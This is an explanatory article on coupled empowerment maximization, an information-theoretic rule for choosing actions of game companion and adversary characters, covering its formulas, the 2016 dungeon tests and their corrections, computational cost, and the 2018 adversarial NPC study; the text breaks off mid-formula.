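# Coupled empowerment maximization for companion characters in games

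## How empowerment is measured and how the companion uses it to choose an action

Coupled empowerment maximization (CEM) is a rule for choosing the actions of a non-player character (NPC), a game character that the computer controls. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) proposed it for companions, characters that travel with the player and help. A companion that follows the rule has no script or stated goal. On each turn, it takes the action that best keeps both its own options and the player's open. CEM measures these options using empowerment, a quantity from information theory that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

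### Why a companion needs a general rule

Designers write the vast majority of companions by hand, as finite state machines (sets of modes with conditions for switching between them) or behaviour trees. These companions can cope with the situations their designers foresaw. But many games generate their levels automatically, and some researchers want programs to generate entire games, including the rules, so designers can't see these situations in advance and write instructions for them.

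Planning methods adapt better but need a specified goal. CAPIR, a planner that Guckelsberger and colleagues discuss, continually estimates the player's intentions and helps the player kill ghosts in a maze. Someone still has to define success in that maze in advance, and again whenever the game changes. Companions that learn by trial and error need a reward specified in the same way, and they also need a lot of training.

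In place of game-specific goals, Guckelsberger and colleagues set out three duties that ought to hold across genres:

- Player integrity: the companion makes sure that the player can go on playing, and acts against anything that limits the player.
- Support: the companion helps the player towards the player's own goals, does not get in the way, and stays where it is able to help.
- Companion integrity: the companion preserves its own existence and ability to act, so that it can support the player in the long run.

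The list ranks the companion's duties, with the player's survival at the top. The duties are a standard for judging the companion's behaviour, not instructions such as "shoot the nearest enemy" or "follow at two paces". The behaviour itself has to come from a calculation about options.

### Measuring one agent's options

Board-game players already had a rough version of the idea. In Othello, a player's mobility, meaning the number of moves open to that player, is a good guide to who stands better. In one of their two founding papers, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, explained why a bare count of moves will not do as a general measure: several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. They therefore treated acting as a kind of signalling. The agent's actions are the message, the world is the channel that carries it, and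 the agent's own later perceptions are what arrives at the other end. The capacity of a channel is the most information, in bits, that a sender can reliably get through it. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later perceptions:

E(s) = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) · p(s′|s,a) · log₂ [ p(s′|s,a) / p(s′|s) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the current state of the game.
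- a is one possible sequence of n actions. The number n is the lookahead.
- p(a) is the probability of choosing that sequence.
- s′ is a sensor state, that is, everything the agent can perceive at the moment when the sequence has ended.
- p(s′|s,a) is the probability that sequence a, begun in state s, leads to sensor state s′. The rules of the game determine it.
- p(s′|s) is the probability of s′ averaged over all the sequences, each with its weight p(a).

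The sum runs over every action sequence and every sensor state. It equals the mutual information between actions and perceptions, which is high when different sequences lead to recognizably different outcomes. "Max over p(a)" means taking the highest value of this sum across all ways of distributing probability over the sequences.

Without chance events, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the agent can reach, as *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows. For example, a character might be able to step north, south, east or west or stay put, and perceive only its own position. (This leaves out shooting and the direction of view, both of which matter in the 2016 game.) With two steps, there are 25 possible sequences. In an open room they end on 13 different cells, so the character's empowerment is log₂ 13,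 or 3.70 bits. In an east-west corridor one cell wide, walls block the steps north and south, so the sequences end on only five cells and empowerment falls to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the other founding paper, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the general formula for n steps on an open grid as log₂(2n² + 2n + 1).

The corridor also shows what the maximization does. If the character picked all 25 sequences equally often, it would end up where it started 11 times out of 25 and at each far end once out of 25. Its final position would then carry about 1.88 bits of information about its actions. The maximization raises this to 2.32 bits by weighting the sequences so that all five cells are equally likely.

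Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. A character that always walks east down the corridor has the same 2.32 bits as one that paces back and forth. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The formula is easy to mistake for a prediction because it contains a probability for every action. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a November 2026 paper on robots and people, warns that the maximizing distribution is used to score a state, not to predict what the human will do. An agent that maximizes empowerment compares the states its next action could lead to and moves to the one with the highest score. It does not draw its actions from the maximizing distribution,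 which may well include sequences that end badly.

An agent's empowerment depends on what it can perceive as well as what it can do. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and computed empowerment over five steps. Far from the box, the value was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Near the box, an agent that could push it and perceive where it went had up to 7.79 bits, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, the value was 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that could not be moved lowered empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits, because it blocked some paths. The same formula covered every case without any special rule for boxes, which makes empowerment attractive for games whose rules may change.

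A dead agent has zero empowerment, because all its actions lead to the same outcome and log₂ 1 is zero. An agent that maximizes its empowerment and looks far enough ahead will therefore avoid being killed, without a separate rule about survival.

Chance lowers empowerment. Two actions that reliably produce two distinguishable results give an agent one bit of empowerment, but they give none if a coin toss decides the result whichever action the agent takes. In a game where characters take turns, the other characters' moves have much the same effect as a coin toss, because they happen between an agent's action and what it next perceives. Counting reachable states is then not enough, and the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all action sequences equally probable, scores each one by how much its outcomes differ from the average, shifts probability towards those with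 higher scores, and repeats until the estimate settles.

How far to look ahead remains a matter of judgement. Salge and colleagues point out that with a single-step lookahead, an agent in a cell whose walls are one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. At the other extreme, an agent looking 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 cells can reach any cell from any other, so every position scores log₂ 100 and the measure gives no reason to prefer one.

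### Coupling the companion to the player

A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would look after itself. The 2016 proposal added the player's empowerment to the sum, on the hypothesis that giving more options to someone who has goals helps them pursue those goals. Guckelsberger and colleagues write that the coupling guides the companion "by means of the player's goals". This is rather strong, since the formula contains no goals. The companion responds to the player's situation, which changes as the player pursues a goal. In many games the situation is a reasonable stand-in for the goal, because progress tends to bring better weapons, more resources or access to new areas. This is not guaranteed, however. Salge, Glackin and Polani had already noted that an empowerment maximizer will not seek out a desired state that offers few options.

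The rule's third ingredient is transfer empowerment, which measures how much one agent's possible actions could change what another agent later perceives. Here, the actions are the companion's and the perceptions are the player's. A companion at the far end of a level may have no action that affects the player's empowerment within its lookahead. All its actions then score the same on that term, so it has no reason to come closer. Transfer empowerment addresses this by favouring positions from which the companion can affect the player.

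This is called operational proximity, and it need not mean physical nearness. A companion that can operate terminals but cannot fight might help most from a distance, by unlocking doors or trapping the player's enemies. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) computed transfer empowerment for an NPC that could only walk or idle. With a lookahead of one step, it was above zero only inside the area that the player could perceive. With three steps, it was also above zero outside that area, decreasing across the positions from which the NPC could still get there in time. Transfer empowerment does not distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence, so it is high even for a companion pointing a gun at the player. Only the term for the player's own empowerment makes that distinction, and reversing its sign produces an adversary.

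The companion gives each available action a the score

score(a) = α_P · ⟨E_player⟩ + α_T · ⟨E_transfer⟩ + α_C · ⟨E_own⟩

and takes the action with the highest score. The angle brackets stand for expected values, which the companion needs because it cannot know what the player will do next. In the 2016 game the weights were 0.5 for the player's empowerment (α_P), 0.3 for transfer empowerment (α_T) and 0.2 for the companion's own (α_C), with a lookahead of n = 2. Guckelsberger and colleagues found these values by experiment and chose them to reflect the ranking of the duties. So the ranking does enter the design by hand, as three numbers. They warn that the same numbers might not work in another game.

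### The order of the calculation

In the 2016 game the player moves first, then the companion, then the enemies. When its turn comes, the companion works through each of its possible actions as follows:

1. It simulates the action.
2. It simulates the enemies' reply. This part is easy, because the enemies in this game behave predictably: they shoot at or chase the nearest character that is not an enemy.
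3. It is now the player's turn in the simulation. The companion computes the player's empowerment at this point.
4. It simulates every move that the player could make, and treats all of them as equally likely.
5. It is now the companion's turn again. For each of the resulting states, the companion computes its own empowerment and its transfer empowerment.
6. It averages the results according to the probability of each state, multiplies them by the weights and adds them up.

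Each empowerment value in steps 3 and 5 requires a further simulation, n actions deep, with the other characters' turns in between. In the 2016 paper, the formula gives the companion's action the time index t, but the accompanying explanation puts it at t+1, after the player's move at t. The explanation is the safer guide because it fits the indices of the later steps, t+3 for the player's empowerment and t+4 for the other two.

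A simpler form of the procedure appeared in the same year, in a paper about artificial agents that make art or music together. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, give an algorithm for two agents and no enemies. For each of its actions, the first agent estimates the situations in which the second agent might find itself and computes the second agent's empowerment there. It then runs through the second agent's possible responses and computes its own empowerment after each. A single weight α between 0 and 1 combines the two:

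score(a) = α · ⟨E_other⟩ + (1 − α) · ⟨E_own⟩

The algorithm lacks the transfer term that the companion paper added. Its printed listing adds up the first agent's empowerment over all the second agent's responses without multiplying by the probability of each response, as an expected value requires. As a result, the agent's own empowerment counts more heavily the more responses the other agent has. The paper also gives a general version for any number of agents, with a separate weight for each and a plus or minus sign according to whether the agent is to help or hinder.

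### One choice, worked through

Suppose an enemy is about to kill the player, and the companion can either step in or run. The figures below, in bits, are invented for illustration.

| Action | Own (× 0.2) | Transfer (× 0.3) | Player (× 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the player | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.7 |
| Flee | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 + 0 + 0 = 0.6 |

The companion protects the player. Fleeing would give the companion 3 bits of empowerment instead of 2, but the player would die and have no empowerment, and no perceptions for the companion to influence. A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would flee. In the 2016 game, it would do so regardless of the player's fate, because Guckelsberger and colleagues kept the two characters' sensors separate. The companion perceives who is nearby and where, but not the player's health.

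The margin in this example is wide. With these weights, fleeing would have to give the companion more than 8.5 bits of its own empowerment to be the better choice. In terms of the weights, the companion flees only if α_C is larger than α_T + 2α_P.

The companion's 2 bits in the first row are an average over the player's possible moves. Suppose five of the player's six moves would leave the companion with 2.4 bits each, and the sixth is a shot that kills it, leaving it with 0. The average is then (5 × 2.4 + 0) / 6 = 2. A player has little reason to shoot an ally, but a companion that considers all moves equally likely gives the shot as much weight as any other move. This assumption caused problems in the tests, and one of the two corrections made afterward addresses it.

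### What the calculation costs

Characters in the 2016 game have six actions: four moves, shooting and idling. That makes 6² = 36 action sequences for a lookahead of two and 6³ = 216 for a lookahead of three, and the other characters' turns make the real total far larger. If only the player is unpredictable, a program that follows every branch must compute the companion's own and transfer empowerment in 36 situations, one for each pair of companion and player actions. Looking two rounds ahead from each situation gives 36² = 1,296 simulated histories, or 46,656 in total. Computing the player's empowerment adds as many as 7,776 more. One more step of lookahead multiplies everything by 36, to nearly two million histories for a single decision. Many histories end in the same state, so a well-written program can avoid some of the work, but the work still grows exponentially with the lookahead.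 It also grows exponentially with the number of coupled agents, as Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge in the paper on creative agents. They suggest coupling each agent to only a few others.

Some kinds of system allow shortcuts for computing the capacity. For continuous movement with linear dynamics, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses water-filling, a standard method that divides a limited amount of signal power among the independent ways in which actions can affect perception. A dungeon with walls and bullets does not meet these conditions. For worlds made of discrete blocks, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) samples action sequences at random and counts the different states they reach. This estimate can be much too low near a bottleneck. If a narrow bridge leads to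 a large open area, for example, very few random sequences cross it, so the count misses most of the states beyond.

Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) replaced the blind sampling with a guided search in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*. The search grows a tree of action sequences from the current state. For each branch, it records how many different sensor states the sequences through it have reached, relative to the number of visits, and it explores the branches that keep reaching new states more often. A small bonus for rarely visited branches keeps the search from focusing on a few branches too early. When time runs out, the agent takes the initial action from which the search has reached the most different states. Three refinements improved the method: giving extra credit for states that no neighbouring branch had found, counting the states along the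 way as well as the final one, and trying all possible last steps of a sequence.

The first test used 1,000 random block worlds, with 12 actions and a lookahead of four. An exhaustive search needed 22,621 calls to the game model, each simulating one action. Salge and colleagues then gave each method half that number, a quarter, an eighth and so on. On these reduced budgets, the refined versions of the tree search picked the best action more often than random sampling did, though random sampling caught up somewhat as the budget approached the full number. With the smallest budgets, the plain tree search was no better than chance.

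The second test was a bridge over lava with a lookahead of ten, which gives 61,917,364,224 possible sequences. No exhaustive answer was available for comparison, but the layout made it obvious that the right first move was towards the bridge. With at most 10,000 calls, the version with all three refinements chose that move in 52% of 100 runs, compared with 2% for random sampling.

Both tests involved a single agent in a deterministic world, where empowerment is a count of reachable states. CEM needs three kinds of empowerment for every candidate action, and a simple count doesn't work because the player's moves are unpredictable. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the European research project INTERCOGAM, lists the faster methods among the project's results on coupled empowerment, but only for discrete and deterministic scenarios. In their 2018 study of adversaries, Guckelsberger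 and colleagues went back to exhaustive computation, with a lookahead of three.

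## The 2016 companion tests and the two corrections they needed

Guckelsberger and colleagues tried the rule in a small dungeon crawler, a game in which the player explores rooms and corridors and fights enemies on the way to a goal. They designed scenes to test each of the three duties and described what the companion did in them. When the plain rule failed in a scene, they changed it and kept the change for later scenes.

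### The dungeon

The game runs in turns on a grid, and each character can move, shoot or idle. A shot only hits within a certain range and in the direction the character faces, and moving changes that direction. Every character has health points and dies when they run out. The companion only has to guess the player's moves, because the enemies are predictable.

Each character perceives its own position, direction of view and health, as well as who is within two cells and where they are. Only the player perceives whether the game is still running, lost or won.

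The rule is meant for automatically generated levels, which dungeon crawlers often have, and movement on a grid keeps the calculation manageable. Guckelsberger and colleagues kept this version very bare, leaving health packs, ammunition, traps and door openers for later work.

### An enemy about to shoot the player

In the first scene, an enemy faces the player, ready to shoot, and the companion faces the enemy. The companion fulfils its duty of player integrity by killing the enemy, even when the enemy is no danger to the companion. It does so whatever the weights on its own empowerment and on transfer empowerment, as long as the weight on the player's empowerment is above zero.

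The reason appears in a map of the player's empowerment with the companion shooting from each possible cell. Empowerment is highest where the companion faces the enemy at close range, and where it stands between the enemy and the player and is hit by the enemy's bullet. Empowerment is lower where the companion faces the player, because it could shoot the player from there.

The weight limit is loose because the companion loses nothing by killing the enemy. Even without the player's term, a companion with some weight on transfer empowerment would have a reason to prevent the player's death, because transfer empowerment also depends on what the player perceives and falls to zero when the player dies. So Guckelsberger and colleagues are not quite right to explain the zero limit by saying that, without that term, the companion has no access to the player's sensor state and so would not "care".

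A more serious problem was that the companion only protected the player if its lookahead was larger than the player's health. With the default lookahead of two, that means a player on the last health point. A player who drops from eight points to seven can still go to the same places and do the same things, so the loss doesn't affect empowerment until death comes within the lookahead. Before then, shooting the player scored the same as not shooting. In Quanta Magazine's interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge said that if the player had ten health points, the companion was indifferent to the loss of the first eight or nine and occasionally shot the player itself.

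A longer lookahead would solve this, but Guckelsberger and colleagues point out that it can be expensive and might make the companion overcautious. They chose to make health matter sooner. Injured animals move and fight less well, whereas many game characters perform perfectly until they drop dead. Health-performance consistency removes this difference by making a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the clearer version of the formula in their 2018 paper on adversaries:

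p_new(r′|a,r) = γ · p(r′|a,r) + (1 − γ), if r′ = r

p_new(r′|a,r) = γ · p(r′|a,r), otherwise

γ = current health / maximum health

Here r is the game state before action a, and r′ is a possible state after it. The action works as the rules prescribe with probability γ, and otherwise nothing happens.

In a simple example, a character on open floor can idle or step in four directions, looks one step ahead and perceives only its position. At full health its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. At half health every step fails half the time. The maximizing distribution leaves out idling, which looks the same as a failed step, and uses the four steps equally. When a step succeeds, the new position shows which of the four the character chose, which gives 2 bits. A failed step gives no information, so empowerment is 1 bit. The same calculation gives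 1.53 bits at three quarters of full health and 0.5 bits at one quarter.

With the correction, every wound reduces the player's empowerment even when the lookahead is short, so the companion protects the player from injury as well as death. Guckelsberger and colleagues regard the correction as a way to save computation and argue that a large enough lookahead would make it unnecessary.

This correction makes the method less general, because someone has to specify which number in the game is health and what its maximum is. Guckelsberger and colleagues had criticized an earlier system, in which characters act on desires such as hunger, for depending on what particular sensors mean, since this makes it unsuitable for games whose content changes. Their own correction has a mild form of the same dependence. They also don't say plainly whether wounded characters fumble during play or only in the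 companion's simulations. If only in the simulations, the companion is using a deliberately false model of the game.

### Following the player through a corridor

In the second scene, which concerns support, the player walks from one room to another through a narrow corridor, and the companion should follow. But the companion's own empowerment is lower in the corridor, because it has fewer places to go. If it maximized only its own empowerment, it would settle in the middle of the room it was already in.

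Transfer empowerment overcomes this barrier by making it unattractive to stay behind. With the other weights at their defaults, the companion follows if the transfer weight is at least 0.3.

That is exactly the default, so there is no room to lower it. The corridor example from the previous section gives a rough sense of scale. A character has 1.38 bits less empowerment in the corridor than in an open room, which takes 0.28 off the companion's score at a weight of 0.2. Ignoring the player's term, moving into the corridor raises the score only if it adds more than 0.92 bits of transfer empowerment at a weight of 0.3, or more than 1.38 bits at a weight of 0.2. How much it adds depends on the level's layout and on what the characters can do, and a designer cannot know either in advance if a program generates the levels. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect the result to carry over to other bottlenecks,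 but they tested only this one.

### Staying close without getting in the way

In the third scene, the companion has to stay near the player without blocking the player's movement. When the companion stands in an adjacent cell in the player's path, the player's empowerment is low, and so is the companion's own, for the same reason. These two terms alone would drive the characters apart, but transfer empowerment draws the companion back, and it ends up diagonally adjacent to the player. It is close by but out of the way there, because no one in this game can move diagonally. From that position it either goes ahead or follows. Guckelsberger and colleagues report no weight limits for this scene.

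The scene revealed a second fault. The companion tended to avoid the player's line of fire, and might even "flee" from the player, because it assumed that the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion was in effect treating the player as "kind of a psychopath".

The trust correction removes certain player actions from the companion's forecast. The companion disregards a player action if all of the following are true:

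- The companion has some empowerment just before the player acts.
- The action can leave the companion with zero empowerment.
- The probability of that result is greater than a threshold τ.

The first condition separates harm caused by the player from harm caused by enemies. If an enemy has already killed the companion in the simulation, the companion's empowerment is zero before the player moves, so the player's action did not cause the loss. The threshold τ keeps actions available that carry only a small risk to the companion and might help the player a great deal. Guckelsberger and colleagues say only that τ is above zero.

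In the previous section's example, the possibility of a fatal shot from the player lowered the companion's average from 2.4 bits to 2. Trust removes that possibility, which restores the average to 2.4 bits. At a weight of 0.2, this adds only 0.08 to the score, but that can decide which of two nearby cells the companion prefers.

The correction applies only when a single action by the player could kill the companion. A shot that would only wound it stays in the forecast, and because of health-performance consistency, a wound now lowers the companion's empowerment, so some of the fear should remain. The correction also applies only to the averaging over the player's next move. The player remains as dangerous as before within the calculation of empowerment itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge that trust has to extend into that calculation. They suggest grading the player's actions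 by how much they raise or lower empowerment, or learning from actual play what players tend to do. They consider some correction of this kind, unlike health-performance consistency, strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

### When both characters are in danger

In the last scene, enemies threaten the companion and the player at the same time, so two of the duties conflict. In the first version, the player has enough health to survive a hit. The companion gets out of its own enemy's way and lets the player take the damage. It then kills the player's enemy before that enemy can kill the player. Finally, the companion and the remaining enemy pursue each other until the companion wins. This order is sensible because both characters survive.

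In the second version, the player has one health point left, and the companion sacrifices itself to save the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues write that this happens "for the default parameter configuration" and a player weight above 0.5. But the default player weight is exactly 0.5, at the edge of that range, so the sentence, read strictly, requires a weight higher than the default. They may have meant "≥ 0.5", which would fit their statement that the default weights work in every scene.

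It is a little surprising that the limit is so high. Suppose the companion dies if it rescues the player, and the player dies if the companion escapes. Transfer empowerment is zero in both cases, because it requires both characters to be alive. The companion will then sacrifice itself if α_P times the player's empowerment exceeds α_C times its own. If the two characters had equal empowerment, any α_P above 0.2 would be enough.

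Health-performance consistency is a likely reason for the difference, because a player close to death has little empowerment left to save. In the one-step example above, a player with one of two health points has 1 bit and an unhurt companion has 2.32. Sacrifice scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and escape scores 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46, so the companion sacrifices itself. If the player had one health point out of four, sacrifice would score only 0.25 and the companion would run. These figures leave out shooting and the second step of lookahead, so they can't reproduce the actual limit, but they suggest that the correction that makes the companion respond to wounds also makes a badly wounded player less worth rescuing.

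### How much the scenes establish

A strength of the tests is that Guckelsberger and colleagues used the same formula, with the same weights, in every scene. It produced defending, following, keeping out of the way and choosing whom to save first, which designers usually write as separate behaviours.

Still, these tests are weak evidence that the rule makes a good companion in general. The same researchers proposed the rule, built the scenes, found the weights by experiment and judged the results by watching. They made both corrections in response to failures in these scenes and did not test the corrected rule on new ones. They also did not compare it with a scripted companion, a planner such as CAPIR or a companion acting at random. A simple script that shoots the nearest enemy and otherwise follows the player might well have passed the first three scenes. The researchers also did not report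 how often the player reached the goal with and without the companion.

Guckelsberger and colleagues left it to future work to test whether anyone would enjoy playing with this companion. They were aware that players can be particular about companions, and they quote one from an earlier study who disliked a companion for heading to the exit before helping.

A later master's thesis at Aalto University, advised by Guckelsberger, supplied the quantitative results that the 2016 paper lacked, though for a different test game. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents* covers 39,240 runs on 120 maps, with varying rules and three settings of the weights. A tree-search program acted as the player, and an NPC that acted at random served as the baseline. The setting meant to be hostile did lower the player's score, but supportive behaviour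 did not emerge. This counts against the 2016 paper's hypothesis that the principle generalizes to a wide range of games, but it doesn't refute the 2016 observations, because a program may make less use of a helpful companion than a person would.

### Whether the rule contains the player's goal

In their conclusion, Guckelsberger and colleagues attribute the companion's behaviour to "inducing the player's goal into the companion's policy". Taken literally, this is wrong. Suppose two players are in the same cell, with the same health and surroundings, but one wants to reach the exit and the other wants to kill every enemy on the level. Every term in the companion's score is the same for both, so the companion does the same thing for both until the players themselves move differently.

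Salge gave Quanta Magazine the example of a laser barrier that would harm the player but not the companion. As the player approaches the beam, the companion has more and more reason to stand in it and block it. Salge interprets the player's approach as meaning "I want to cross this now". But the companion would give the same help to a player who had wandered over with no intention of crossing, so its behavior doesn't show that it recognizes a goal.

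The game's goal enters the calculation only through the player's sensor, which registers a win. In the formula, though, a win is one more distinguishable outcome, worth no more than a loss. There may even be an incentive against winning, because if play stops when the player wins, no later action makes any difference and the player's empowerment is zero, just as it is after death. Guckelsberger and colleagues do not explain how their program scores a game that the player has won.

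The hypothesis behind the coupling, that having options is useful for most goals, is easier to defend. In CORDIS's *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, Salge said the companion tries to preserve the player's empowerment "so you can get what you want". *AvE* (2020), a paper on machines that assist people, similarly argues that a helper can keep a person's options open without knowing their goal. It also acknowledges that this method cannot outperform a helper that does know the goal.

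The argument fails where pursuing a goal means giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. In a dungeon, the exit might lie at the end of a long corridor, where the player's empowerment is lower than in the room outside. The 2016 companion could do little about this because it cannot move the player, but a companion that could push the player or lock doors might have a reason to keep the player out of the corridor. People can also have too many options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) points out that an empowerment maximizer would offer people as many choices as possible, even though people make more mistakes when they have more choices.

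By 2018, Guckelsberger and colleagues were more careful in their description. They wrote that they did not represent the player's goal, that the rule worked implicitly on the player's path towards it, and that they expected inferring goals explicitly to produce better adversaries. They also limited the claim to games in which progress brings more options and influence, which they believe is true of most games. This is reasonable, but it makes the rule's success depend on the game's design.

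### Weights, predictability and explicit rules

Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid setting the weights by hand. The first is a strict order of priority. The companion chooses the action that is best for the player's empowerment, and considers transfer and then its own empowerment only to break ties. They argue that the companion's survival would follow from its support for the player, since a dead companion can't help. This is doubtful with a lookahead of two steps. The companion might sacrifice itself for a tiny gain in the player's options, because the later harm to the player would lie beyond its lookahead.

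The second suggestion is to evolve the weights by having a general game-playing program play the game many times. This could work, but it requires a measure of how well each set of weights did. Using the player's score or win rate as that measure would reintroduce the game's goal at the design stage.

They also accept that a studio may need to know what its characters will do. For such cases they propose fixing the companion's behaviour before release, or using the rule only to give designers ideas. A third option is to add explicit prohibitions to the rule, which would also save computation by ruling out branches of the search. They left prohibitions out of the tests to see how much behaviour the rule could produce without them. A ban on shooting the player would have stopped the stray shots immediately, but the companion would still have ignored the player's injuries until death was close.

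## Turning the companion into an adversary

If the companion's rule subtracts the player's empowerment instead of adding it, the NPC looks for actions that leave the player with fewer options. Guckelsberger and colleagues allowed for this in the 2016 paper on agents that make art or music together, which they wrote with Rob Saunders. Their general rule covers any number of agents:

score(a) = ± α_n · ⟨E_n⟩ ± … ± α_2 · ⟨E_2⟩ + α_1 · ⟨E_1⟩

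Agent 1 chooses the action, and its own empowerment always has a plus sign. The signs for the other agents can differ, so a character could support one agent and hinder another at the same time.

### Constraints that teach and constraints that harm

Guckelsberger and colleagues treat antagonism as imposing constraints on someone and support as helping someone overcome them. In a painting class, a student who suggests a different brush to a classmate is supportive. A teacher who insists on one technique is antagonistic, but a student may benefit by mastering that technique or finding a new way to get the same result. This is positive antagonism, and its constraints are temporary. Negative antagonism imposes permanent constraints and can amount to sabotage.

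The formula doesn't distinguish a positive antagonist, which constrains a person to help them, from an agent that only hinders them. Both need a minus sign on the person's empowerment, and no term represents how long a constraint should last or whether anyone is learning from it. An agent that takes a painter's brushes to minimize the painter's empowerment never has a reason to give them back. Guckelsberger and colleagues recognize that a positive antagonist might struggle to judge the timing of its constraints, and they suggest plain minimization as a "shortcut" when a machine works with a person. This seems optimistic, because someone would still have to decide when to switch the sign back.

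They then considered what such agents might do in three existing systems, none of which had any antagonistic behaviour:

- Drawing Apprentice is a program that takes turns with a person to draw on a virtual canvas. It could offer the person only thick brushes or cold colours. It could also display the canvas in grey while keeping the colours internally, which would make the person practise painting in shades of grey.
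- Shimon is a robot that improvises on the marimba with a human pianist. It could support the pianist by playing a tune that leaves room for many responses.
- Curious Whispers is a group of robots that play tunes to one another. A hostile robot could make a noise that stops the others from telling the tunes apart. Robots with a different range of tones might then move to the part that the noise doesn't cover, and the group's tunes would become more varied.

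On the grey canvas, the person can still choose any colour, but empowerment falls because many of the choices now look alike.

These predictions are informed guesses, because Guckelsberger and colleagues ran no experiment and computed no empowerment values for the three systems. They said the most important next step was a test in a real system.

### The 2018 study

Two years later, Guckelsberger and colleagues, now with the games researcher Julian Togelius, tested the idea in their dungeon crawler by setting a single NPC against a player who has to reach a goal tile. They called the rule coupled empowerment minimization, although the NPC still maximizes its own empowerment. The NPC looked three steps ahead. The default weights were 0.5 for the NPC's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment, which still keeps the NPC in a position to affect the player.

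The invented figures from the first section, in which an enemy is about to kill the player, show what these weights do:

| Action | Own (× 0.5) | Transfer (× 0.1) | Player (× −0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the player | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.1 |
| Flee | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 + 0 − 0 = 1.5 |

The NPC now leaves the player to die. This alone doesn't prove it is hostile, because an NPC that gave no weight to the player's empowerment would also flee, scoring 1.5 for fleeing and 1.1 for staying. The effect of the negative weight on the player's empowerment is visible only in cases where the NPC goes out of its way to harm the player.

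By default, the characters could only move or idle, had two health points each and perceived other characters within three cells. Guckelsberger and colleagues then added abilities, such as shooting, pushing, flying and healing, and new level features. They kept health-performance consistency, the correction that makes a wounded character's actions fail more often. They don't describe a trust correction, which an adversary has little need for because it has good reason to expect the player to shoot.

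The experimenters moved the player's character themselves and described how the NPC responded. They focused on the combinations of levels and abilities that changed its behaviour most. The results therefore show what the rule can produce, but not how often it produces anything interesting.

### An opportunist and a daredevil

The first level is an arena divided by a wall with a narrow gap at each end. The NPC starts in the upper half and the player in the lower half. The NPC's own empowerment is highest in the middle of its half and particularly low in the gaps, while transfer empowerment draws it towards the player.

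With the default weights and the ability to shoot, the NPC stays in its half and kills the player with two shots if the player enters. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this type an opportunist. When they changed the weight on the player's empowerment to −1.0 and lowered the weight on the NPC's own empowerment, the NPC became a "daredevil" that chases the player and shoots.

A rough calculation shows why the weights matter here. Suppose entering a gap lowers the NPC's own empowerment by 1 bit. At the default weight, this lowers the score by 0.5, and transfer empowerment would have to rise by 5 bits to offset it. If the weight on the NPC's own empowerment is 0.1, a rise of 1 bit is enough. The heavier weight on the player's empowerment gives the NPC another reason to attack.

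Guckelsberger and colleagues give the daredevil's weight on its own empowerment as 0.1 in the text, but as 0 in the caption of the figure that shows the chase. With a weight of 0, the NPC avoids death only because a dead NPC has no transfer empowerment. The difference would matter if the player could shoot, but the player in this scenario was unarmed, so either value might well have produced the chase. When the player was armed too, the NPC dodged and kept its distance.

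### Pushing the player into lava

In the second level, the two characters face each other on a platform surrounded by lava. Each has four health points and loses one for every time step spent in the lava.

An NPC that can only move and idle walks up to the player and gets in the way. When it can also push, it pushes the player into the lava and then blocks every route the player tries to take back. No one programmed it to use lava against the player. It does so because the player's empowerment is low in the lava, where few sequences of actions lead back to the platform alive.

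Guckelsberger and colleagues also tested unequal abilities. The NPC could fly and attack from a distance, while the player had only close-range attacks on the ground. The NPC escaped over the lava, then came back to shoot when the player turned away. In another version, both characters could push and fight at close range, and a tile in the middle of the platform restored health. When the NPC was close to death, it took over the tile, pushing the player off if necessary.

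### Healing as a form of control

The strangest result came when the experimenters gave the pushing NPC the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was nearly dead, it began restoring one health point per time step, exactly as much as the lava took away. The player stayed alive, but too weak to get back to the platform.

The negated term for the player's empowerment favours letting the player die, because a dead player has zero empowerment, the lowest possible value. The other two terms favour healing the player. Transfer empowerment falls to zero when the player dies, and the NPC probably loses some of its own empowerment too. It can perceive where a nearby player is, so pushing a living player about gives its actions more distinguishable results, much as the movable box in the first section raised the empowerment of the agent that could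 push it.

The NPC will therefore heal the player if

α_own · (own empowerment lost if the player dies) + α_T · (transfer empowerment) > |α_P| · (player's empowerment if healed)

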